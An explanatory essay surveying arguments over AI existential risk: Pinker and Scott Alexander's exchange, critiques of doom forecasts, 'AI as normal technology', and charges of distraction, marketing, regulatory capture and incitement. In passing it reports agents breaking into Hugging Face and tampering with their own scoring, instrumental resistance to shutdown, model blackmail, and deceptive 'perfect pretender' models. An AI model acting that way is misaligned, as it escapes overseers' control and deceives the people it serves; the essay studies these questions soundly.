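Simple arithmetic supports the complaint about chains. The general catastrophe claim has four steps. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it falls to about 6 per cent. So a chain of plausible steps can easily lead to an improbable conclusion, which people who find each step convincing tend to forget. But a 6 per cent chance of losing everything is not small, and other chains may lead to the same outcome. Pinker's point is a good reason to be less confident in the claim, but it doesn't justify ignoring the subject.

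Advocates answer the charge about domination with instrumental convergence, the idea that some actions help with almost any final goal. Resisting a shutdown and getting more computing power are two examples. A system could therefore take control of things without valuing control.

The Hugging Face agents are a better example than Bostrom's paper clip maker because they are real and their goal was ordinary. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI describes what they did as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Russell says in the same article that after breaking into Hugging Face they "took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". Pinker seems to be right that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but the incident suggests that a system can grab resources without one. It provides much less evidence about whether a system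 would try to take them from humanity permanently.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker's views. In June he had estimated a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and had called for better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development.

Pinker and Alexander had been on good terms. Pinker (2021) defended Alexander against the New York Times in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*. Alexander had once written that people who lost respect for Pinker over "all that stupid stuff about AI" were making a mistake. In a passage quoted in *Steven Pinker*, a collection of quotations, he advised readers to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and discard the bad ones.

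By September Alexander had lost patience with Pinker's social media posts and publicly challenged him to a debate about AI. Podcasters and debating societies offered to host it before Pinker had answered. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and instead wrote an open letter, which the online magazine Quillette published in late September. He apologised for any offence, denied having made personal attacks, and gave four arguments that AI was less dangerous than Alexander believed.

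Pinker also makes some concessions in the letter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relayed a report by The Decoder. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, but thinks doom scenarios don't help anyone deal with these dangers. He thinks careful safety engineering does help, if it rests on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

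Alexander replied by early October and was much less polite. He wrote that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and that he thought Pinker's writing on AI had been "dishonorable". He promised to answer the arguments first and discuss Pinker's honour afterwards.

He answers the first argument by saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He says he needs no theory of intelligence beyond that, but he offers some evidence that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He also reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one general factor accounts for about 80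 per cent of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. A model's overall ability therefore largely predicts how it will compare with other models on a particular test, whether in grammar or in software engineering.

Alexander also recalls a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't a single quantity. A snake, for example, can be very long but only a few inches high. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, so a word can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones.

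That refutes the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but not the rest of Pinker's argument. The 80 per cent comes from models that developers built in broadly similar ways, and it describes how those models differ from one another, not what a future model could do to the world. A system that ranked high on the scale would still have to run experiments. Pinker could accept everything said about the cruise ship and still ask how a superintelligence would find out which virus kills people without growing any.

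Advocates may not need the single scale. A system that is excellent at hacking but can't fold a towel could still be very dangerous. The risk of catastrophe depends on specific abilities, so neither uneven abilities nor a high average score shows whether a system is dangerous.

Shapira gave the quarrel a podcast segment, "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?", in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker probably doesn't owe one, and the letters are more useful than a debate would have been because each man had to quote what the other had written.

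The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Max Tegmark says that thinking through how AI could go catastrophically wrong is safety engineering, while Pinker recommends safety engineering as the alternative to thinking that way. Tegmark, Pinker and Amodei would all let independent people check the companies' work. Pinker also asks for human control, which is what Alexander is afraid of losing.

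Pinker and Alexander differ over which hazards belong on the engineer's list. Pinker's list already includes agents without enough constraints. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control in similarly practical terms, as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An engineer can work on that problem without deciding whether it would end in extinction. Alexander worries that this engineer would be tempted to leave out the worst cases.

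### Unfalsifiable stories

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain about the evidence for AI catastrophe. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they consider it the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom.

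Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues looked for evidence in the chapter that makes the main argument and found a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, and effectively no experiments.

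A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues ask the theory's supporters to predict something about weaker systems that people can check now, since they agree it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they argue, supporters can only explain each new result after it arrives.

The book's online appendix does list some cases, among them Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and models that chose in a hypothetical scenario to let a person die to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, noting that Hitler was a real person. This answers the description of AI as "alien", but it is not very comforting. They add that the behaviour is rare, as it is among people, which matters a good deal if the system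 is a chatbot but less if it is a machine nobody can overrule.

Their best argument compares AI to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be planning to poison everyone, and a poisoner would seem just as friendly as a generous person. They argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. Millions of people use AI every day, they say, and "rarely, if ever" catch it plotting to kill everyone.

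Probability theory shows how far this goes. Compare the hypothesis that a model is pretending to be friendly with the hypothesis that it is friendly. After someone sees it behave well,

odds of pretending afterwards = odds before × *P*(good behaviour | pretending) / *P*(good behaviour | friendly)

A perfect pretender behaves well every time, just as a friendly model does, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares call a trained chatbot's friendliness poor evidence. A clumsy pretender slips now and then, which makes the fraction slightly less than 1, and these small reductions compound over millions of conversations. Barnett and colleagues therefore have strong evidence against clumsy pretenders but none against perfect ones. The odds that a model is a perfect pretender remain whatever they were before anyone observed its behavior. Those odds are low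 for a colleague because people know a great deal about colleagues. They know much less about AI models, which, unlike colleagues, have been trained millions of times to appear generous.

Part of the dispute about those starting odds concerns a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target in the same way. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection could change only the genome, which doesn't store what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI model, directly adjusts all of the model's internal numbers. They think training resembles upbringing more than evolution. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

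This is a real weakness in the analogy. But developers who can adjust every number in a model still see only the behaviour that appears in training. OpenAI's developers presumably had that kind of access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Advocates sometimes reply that the sceptics' position is just as hard to test. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to be friendly and someone who expects it to kill everyone may predict the same well-behaved chatbots until the day it arrives. The reply is partly right, since a claim that people can't yet test may still be true, and neither side can treat the lack of a test as evidence. But the harder a claim is to test, the less confident anyone should be in it, and the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a very confident claim. This objection barely applies to an advocate as unsure of the outcome as Evan Hubinger.

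Barnett and colleagues accept that some risks deserve concern. They say the most plausible ones have "direct precedents in existing AI systems", such as reward hacking. They wrote this eight months before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents tried to tamper with their own scoring and broke into another company. By their own standard, more risks are now plausible, but extinction still isn't one of them.

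How much longer depends on how one reads the attack. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI simply failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames journalists for accepting the industry's dramatic version. But most of what he describes is compatible with the advocates' account. A capable system that gets past weak restrictions by logically pursuing its task is close to what they have been warning about, as is a company that leaves its restrictions weak.

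### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to the catastrophe claim more than a rebuttal of it. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

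Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Laboratories can invent quickly, but the later stages are slower because they involve safety rules, retraining, legal work and changes in habits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

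Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A long chain of events lies between a more capable model and its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. In their view, many of the limits on an AI's power come from what people allow it to do, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists available controls, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. These are all standard engineering, so these two sceptics also have a claim to the engineer's role.

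Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt how much anyone can foresee. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which the two say hasn't happened. Chatbots have drawn some users into delusions, which few people expected. They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted. This challenges Tegmark's premise that people have to find the failures beforehand. The challenge is a good one for harms that a society can survive, but resilience doesn't help against a harm that leaves nobody to recover.

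The main published reply to *AI as Normal Technology* is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It disputes six theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. It also objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. That objection matters because the label describes how much people know about a risk, not how large the risk is.

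The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against one part of the thesis. OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible in its own systems, so the harm came during development, before any of the slow stages had begun. But the remedy is largely the one Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Tighter access and better monitoring might have stopped the attack without anyone first solving alignment. The AI Futures Project doubts that such controls would hold a far more capable system.

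Narayanan has kept to his position in 2026. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he calls existential threats a valid worry and says he is glad people are researching them, but he still expects the bottlenecks to last for decades. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". They fear that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

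Some readers have complained that the word "normal" doesn't fit. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself foresees AI systems that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and say that in an ideal world they would have called their essay "AI as Technology".

Narayanan and Kapoor place a limit on their thesis that matters more than the paper's title. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but of what comes after it they write, "We do not know." They compare predicting that later period to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which they say would have been futile. This is a more careful form of LeCun's argument. But several companies now say that they are building superintelligence, whereas nobody in 1780 was raising money to build a power station.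 The advocates are worried about roughly the period that Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to predict.

### The sceptics' record on capability

Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models. Alexander's reply traces Pinker's doubts back to 2019, the year of GPT-2. In 2022 they argued over a test from Gary Marcus, who had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker observed that the AIs of the day couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By 2026, Alexander notes, an internal OpenAI model had reportedly solved the Navier–Stokes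 problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

Alexander is an opponent and chose the examples, but Pinker has conceded the general point. Each time, Pinker mistook something that current models did badly for something such models could never do. Anyone who now says that AI can't do something the catastrophe scenarios require should probably add "yet". Narayanan and Kapoor added it in the title "AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research" in August 2026. They were bolder in June, when they wrote that AI hadn't replaced software engineers "and won't".

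In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what he thought 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. One forecaster is a small sample, but his record fits their view that knowing a model is more capable helps people surprisingly little in predicting what will happen next.

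The failed predictions most weaken the argument from prematurity, since Ng's comparison only works if the danger is far away. They also weaken Pinker's argument that AI's uneven abilities are a reason to expect a ceiling, but they don't affect his distinction between intelligence and a wish to dominate. Barnett and colleagues never relied on AI being weak, and they count the rapid improvement of language models as evidence for their side, because the models became easier to direct as they became more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, thought it "strange" that disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 brought them new readers, because one product release is such weak evidence of where AI is going.

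Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, goes furthest in separating the two questions. He has argued that people may already have built something like AGI, yet in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* he calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people take from films. He won't rule it out, but he ranks it with an alien landing. But the source of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, and Russell's reply about the killer gerbils applies equally to the aliens. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* is more cautious, calling the forecasts of doom guesswork and, for now, science fiction, but saying that after Hugging Face it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

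## What critics say about those who warn

Critics who regard the forecasts as guesswork still have to explain why so many well-informed people make them. Many critics also think the warnings do harm, whatever the truth about superintelligence. They say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, advertises AI products, helps large companies shape the rules that govern them, and is closer to religion than to research. They also say it incites violence, a charge given new force by an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

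### Distraction from present harms

The charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms comes mainly from people who study the harm that existing AI does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, sees talk of extinction as a diversion tactic by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in Prospect that if people build regulations around "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) lists data centres and AI weapons among the things the public overlooks while executives get rich.

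The linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Philip Ball, who quotes her in Prospect, adds that they are credulous towards people in the industry, whether enthusiasts or doomers, and ignore outside critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Stilgoe's complaint is also about attention, but a newspaper could answer Bender's by interviewing more linguists about extinction without addressing Stilgoe's.

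Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the charge as a formal argument so that they could check its parts. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper isn't neutral. In their version the argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
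2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

For each effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics, politicians and campaigners, and Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. They add that tobacco and energy executives, who dominated policy debates in their fields, usually played down dangers. Technology companies have also talked about present problems. In 2024, Google's chief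 executive called his product's inaccurate historical images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

The paper is persuasive about causes, since nobody has shown that talk of extinction, rather than ChatGPT, brought in the investment. Its evidence about politicians is weaker because it rests on a few dated examples. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risk, and within weeks he signed a law on companion chatbots. This suggests that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm in the same session, though the evidence comes from only one state.

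The formal version is also easier to attack than what Stilgoe says. His argument depends only on the last effect, that lawmakers aim at the wrong target, and not on the claims about investment or self-regulation. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort.

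### An experiment on distraction

If the charge is true of the general public, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

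Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

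The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings, with the adjusted *P* value in brackets. A low *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
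|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
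| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, as one would expect. If the distraction charge were right, the last four rows should all be negative, but only one is. That fall of 0.42 points, in Study 2, isn't trivial and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in the third study between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 looks unlikely.

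Some advocates claim too much for these results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". In her own summary, published by the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She and Gilardi measured what people said after reading five headlines once. They did not measure the effect of reading such headlines for years, and their participants weren't senators, editors or heads of foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

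Those gaps matter because a person can worry about both bias and extinction, but institutions have to divide limited time and money between them. A Senate committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to extinction can't also devote it to police software, and a foundation can't spend the same grant money on both.

On the other hand, a frightening subject may attract new hearings and money. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writes that if total attention is fixed, the two fields can gain it only at each other's expense. But if alarm about extinction increases the total, some of the increase may go to AI ethics and leave it better off. He cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew after that spring's open letters. GPT-4 came out the same spring, though, and might have caused the growth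 even without the letters.

Häggström, who mostly sympathises with AI safety, found that demands for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected them from both. Qureshi, summarising a podcast about the growing anti-AI coalition of unions, environmentalists and social conservatives, reports that some in the safety community worry in turn that this movement could distract people from the biggest risks, though others disagree.

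### Marketing

Other critics think the warnings sell AI. When a company's own staff say its product could end the human race, the product sounds very powerful, and customers and investors may not want to miss out. George Arison, chief executive of the dating app Grindr, made this case to the BBC at an investors' conference in September 2026. In MyJoyOnline's *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*, a reprint of the BBC's report, he allows that people at Anthropic may believe what they say, but suggests that their warnings are also a great way to attract investors. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and in his view a company can justify such a valuation only by claiming that it will take over every industry.

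Arison told the BBC that the warnings had led him to instruct some of Grindr's engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology. His reaction is evidence against the claim that the warnings are advertising, since they lost Anthropic some business.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argues that the losses could be much larger. Many Americans already dislike AI, and politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. The companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. If the warnings were marketing, he writes, they were "a massive failure". That same week Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety". This fits Kantrowitz's argument, although "everything" presumably included OpenAI's agents breaking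 into Hugging Face as well as anything Coxon had posted.

Kantrowitz's reply is convincing for autumn 2026 but less so for the years before it. A company can profit from a vague impression that its technology is very powerful and still lose money when an employee says the technology may kill its customers. Gary Marcus's version of the charge is about vague talk of power, and he thinks a decade of it made the companies rich. The BBC's report has only conflicting anecdotes about what moves investors. One investor at the conference was looking forward to reading Anthropic's share documents, and his main question was whether the company made a profit.

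If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, more companies would probably use it. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on and would gain from any boom, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He may believe that, or he may think reassurance sells more chips. Either way, people who sell AI don't all agree that fear is good for business.

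Kantrowitz thinks speaking out can be good marketing for the speaker. Podcasts, publishers and lobby groups all have something to offer someone who leaves an AI company with a warning. That is a fair point about incentives, and he adds that it doesn't invalidate the warnings. Coxon, for one, gave up his unvested shares to make his warning.

### Regulatory capture

Critics also charge that some of those who warn about AI stand to profit from regulation. The best-known statement of this charge is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had used it to explain why some regulations win support from unlikely allies. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal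 competitors. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if licensing rules protected them from start-ups and free, open models. He argued that the bootleggers usually get what they want.

His mechanism is real, and it doesn't require anyone to lie, because a rule can protect the public and also protect the largest firms from smaller competitors. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a large firm as for a small one. If a safety programme costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

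In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its policy work, published an essay on technological optimism and appropriate fear. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, but said that when they turn on the light, the shapes are real creatures. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was using fear in a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture. He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing.

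Readers can check part of Sacks's accusation against SB 53, the California law on catastrophic risk that Anthropic had endorsed. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei pointed to this threshold and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

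That is a good answer about SB 53, because a law that spares small firms is unlikely to crush them, but it doesn't settle the wider question. A large company may accept a mild law to head off a harsher one, or because the law requires things it already does. If Sacks described the lobbying accurately, his complaint about rules for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is stronger, since those rules would also cover small firms. The accusation therefore has to be judged separately for each bill.

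By September 2026 some critics had extended the charge to OpenAI. The BBC's report mentions a theory that Anthropic was spreading fear so that new rules would shut out competitors and leave it and OpenAI with a duopoly. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, accused Coxon of "ridiculous hyperbole" but then called Amodei's proposal to slow development "an important step forward".

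The charges of distraction and capture are hard to reconcile. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* complained that stories of doom weaken calls for regulation, while Sacks complains that they have produced far too much of it. Both might be partly right if the stories lead to many rules about the wrong things, but then each complaint needs evidence about what the rules contain, not just their number.

The charges of marketing and regulatory capture are aimed at people with something to sell. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that people have often dismissed technology leaders' dire predictions on both grounds. Neither charge explains why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely, or why Häggström, a mathematician with no AI company, should agree with him. Andreessen answered in 2023 that universities, think tanks and campaign groups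 pay people to worry about AI, so some of the "Baptists", who sincerely believe the warnings, are also "bootleggers", who profit from them. A salary does give someone a financial interest, but a professor's pay doesn't rise when a start-up fails, and an unpaid campaigner has even less to gain. The charge is therefore weaker against people further removed from the AI companies.

### Religion and ridicule

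Critics who accept that the advocates are sincere sometimes say that their sincerity is the problem. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Washington Post* article about students at elite universities, in which critics say that claims about an AI apocalypse "sound closer to a religion than research". The claims resemble a religious story in that they have an almost all-powerful being, a day of reckoning and a small group who saw it coming.

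The resemblance alone proves little, since a plain description of nuclear war would also sound like the Book of Revelation. Both sides also use religious language. In a 2025 lecture series in San Francisco, the investor Peter Thiel warned of a Luddite antichrist.

The charge of holding a creed has more content if it means that evidence can't change the believers' minds. That doesn't fit Amodei, who changed his mind about slowing development and named the events that persuaded him. It may fit some of the more confident advocates, but to show this, critics need to find evidence that should have changed those advocates' minds and didn't.

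After Coxon's resignation, the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind what they thought of the warnings. Some laughed instead of arguing, with replies that included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave no details or evidence for it.

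Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said people in the industry joked because they had been hearing for years that AI was going to kill everyone. That would explain why the idea bored them, but not why they would disbelieve it. Jain had just founded an AI safety research company, and he named concrete dangers that he wants people to prevent, such as hackers getting round a model's restrictions.

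Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted the warnings because, he said, there was no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. He is right about "inevitably", but an advocate who puts the chance at 10 per cent isn't claiming that it is inevitable, and needs much less evidence than one who is.

Other staff took the opposite view. Ghaffary reports that many employees at several companies, including former colleagues, supported Coxon. In late July more than 1,000 people across the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for some way to slow development. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week, said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

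A thousand signatures outnumber a handful of jokes, but people who sign petitions and people who answer reporters are both self-selected, so neither group shows what most laboratory staff believe. Together they still make it hard to claim that "the people building AI" agree on the subject, whichever view the claim attributes to them.

### Incitement to violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. She also describes a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill. Within days, gunfire was reported at or near the same house.

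Abrams argues that apocalyptic language can make violence more likely, because people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She finds this pattern in the Islamic State, among white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society, and in Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who bombed people for nearly 20 years to bring down industrial technology. She also cites the recent case of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Their leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams notes that this leader did not represent the wider community in which such worries are common.

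These cases show that a belief in catastrophe can accompany violence and be used to justify it. They can't show how often this happens, because Abrams looks only at people who became violent. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter in 2023, and hardly any advocates have attacked anyone. But a low rate is less reassuring when the audience is large. If one person in ten million responds to a warning with violence, a warning that reaches 100 million produces ten attackers.

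Much of the blame fell on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because of his March 2023 article in *TIME*. In it he called for an international treaty to halt the training of large AI systems, and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres. Andreessen was among those who seized on the word "airstrikes" at the time as proof that the movement was violent.

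Liron Shapira, a podcaster and member of the campaign group PauseAI, invited anyone who blamed the article for the attacks to debate him. The investor Steven Balik did so in Shapira's emergency episode. Balik said that a man who mentions airstrikes can expect people to call him some sort of terrorist, but he also said Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air". Shapira answered that the article was about what governments should do when somebody breaks a treaty.

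Shapira has the better reading of the article. Yudkowsky was writing about action by states, and a person who wants armed police to stop smugglers isn't asking citizens to shoot them. His proposal is still violent, since an airstrike on another country's data centre could kill people and start a war. Critics can reasonably attack it as policy, but that is different from accusing him of inciting a man with a petrol bomb.

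PauseAI had a more direct connection with the suspect. Shapira says the suspect had joined the group's online forum and written about 30 messages there. He says that when some of them hinted that the suspect might take matters into his own hands, other members told him clearly that this was not what they did. Shapira called both attacks "extremely unacceptable". He has a reason to defend the group, but the response he describes is what one would want from a campaign when a member starts talking that way.

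Abrams and Balik both blame AI companies as well as campaigners. Many of Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language come from heads of companies, including Altman, who told a Senate subcommittee about his "worst fears". She thinks AI leaders must be open about the risks but should rely on facts, not fear, and she quotes Amodei's call for "sober, fact-based" discussion. Balik wants the laboratories to speak more practically about what they are building and whom it will help.

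This advice is sensible for anyone who exaggerates, but it is harder to follow for someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who sincerely puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. He can't state that belief without frightening some people. When he states it, he can also say how unsure he is, explain what lawful action he wants people to take, and reject violence. If he kept the estimate to himself to avoid provoking an attacker, the public would lose information it needs to decide what his company should be allowed to do.

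## What those who warn say about their critics

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe compare their critics to climate change deniers, or expect AI companies to fund efforts to cast doubt on the risks, as tobacco companies once did with smoking. Others think most sceptics have never learned the arguments they reject.

### Denial

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in April 2023, a month after his institute's pause letter, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that a large asteroid is heading for Earth and that half of all astronomers give it at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. In *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film satirising the response to climate change, the scientists' deflection plan loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and "asteroid denial". Tegmark thought the film was an even better parody of the response to AI, which he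 described as a combination of "denial, mockery, and resignation".

He restates the objections he hears as remarks about the asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the view that machines can't match human intelligence, and "It won't hit us for a long time" stands for Andrew Ng's remark about Mars. But several of the people on his list aren't denying anything. Someone who thinks talk of extinction distracts from surveillance may well believe that machines can match human intelligence, and someone who wants superintelligence for the wealth it could create must believe it.

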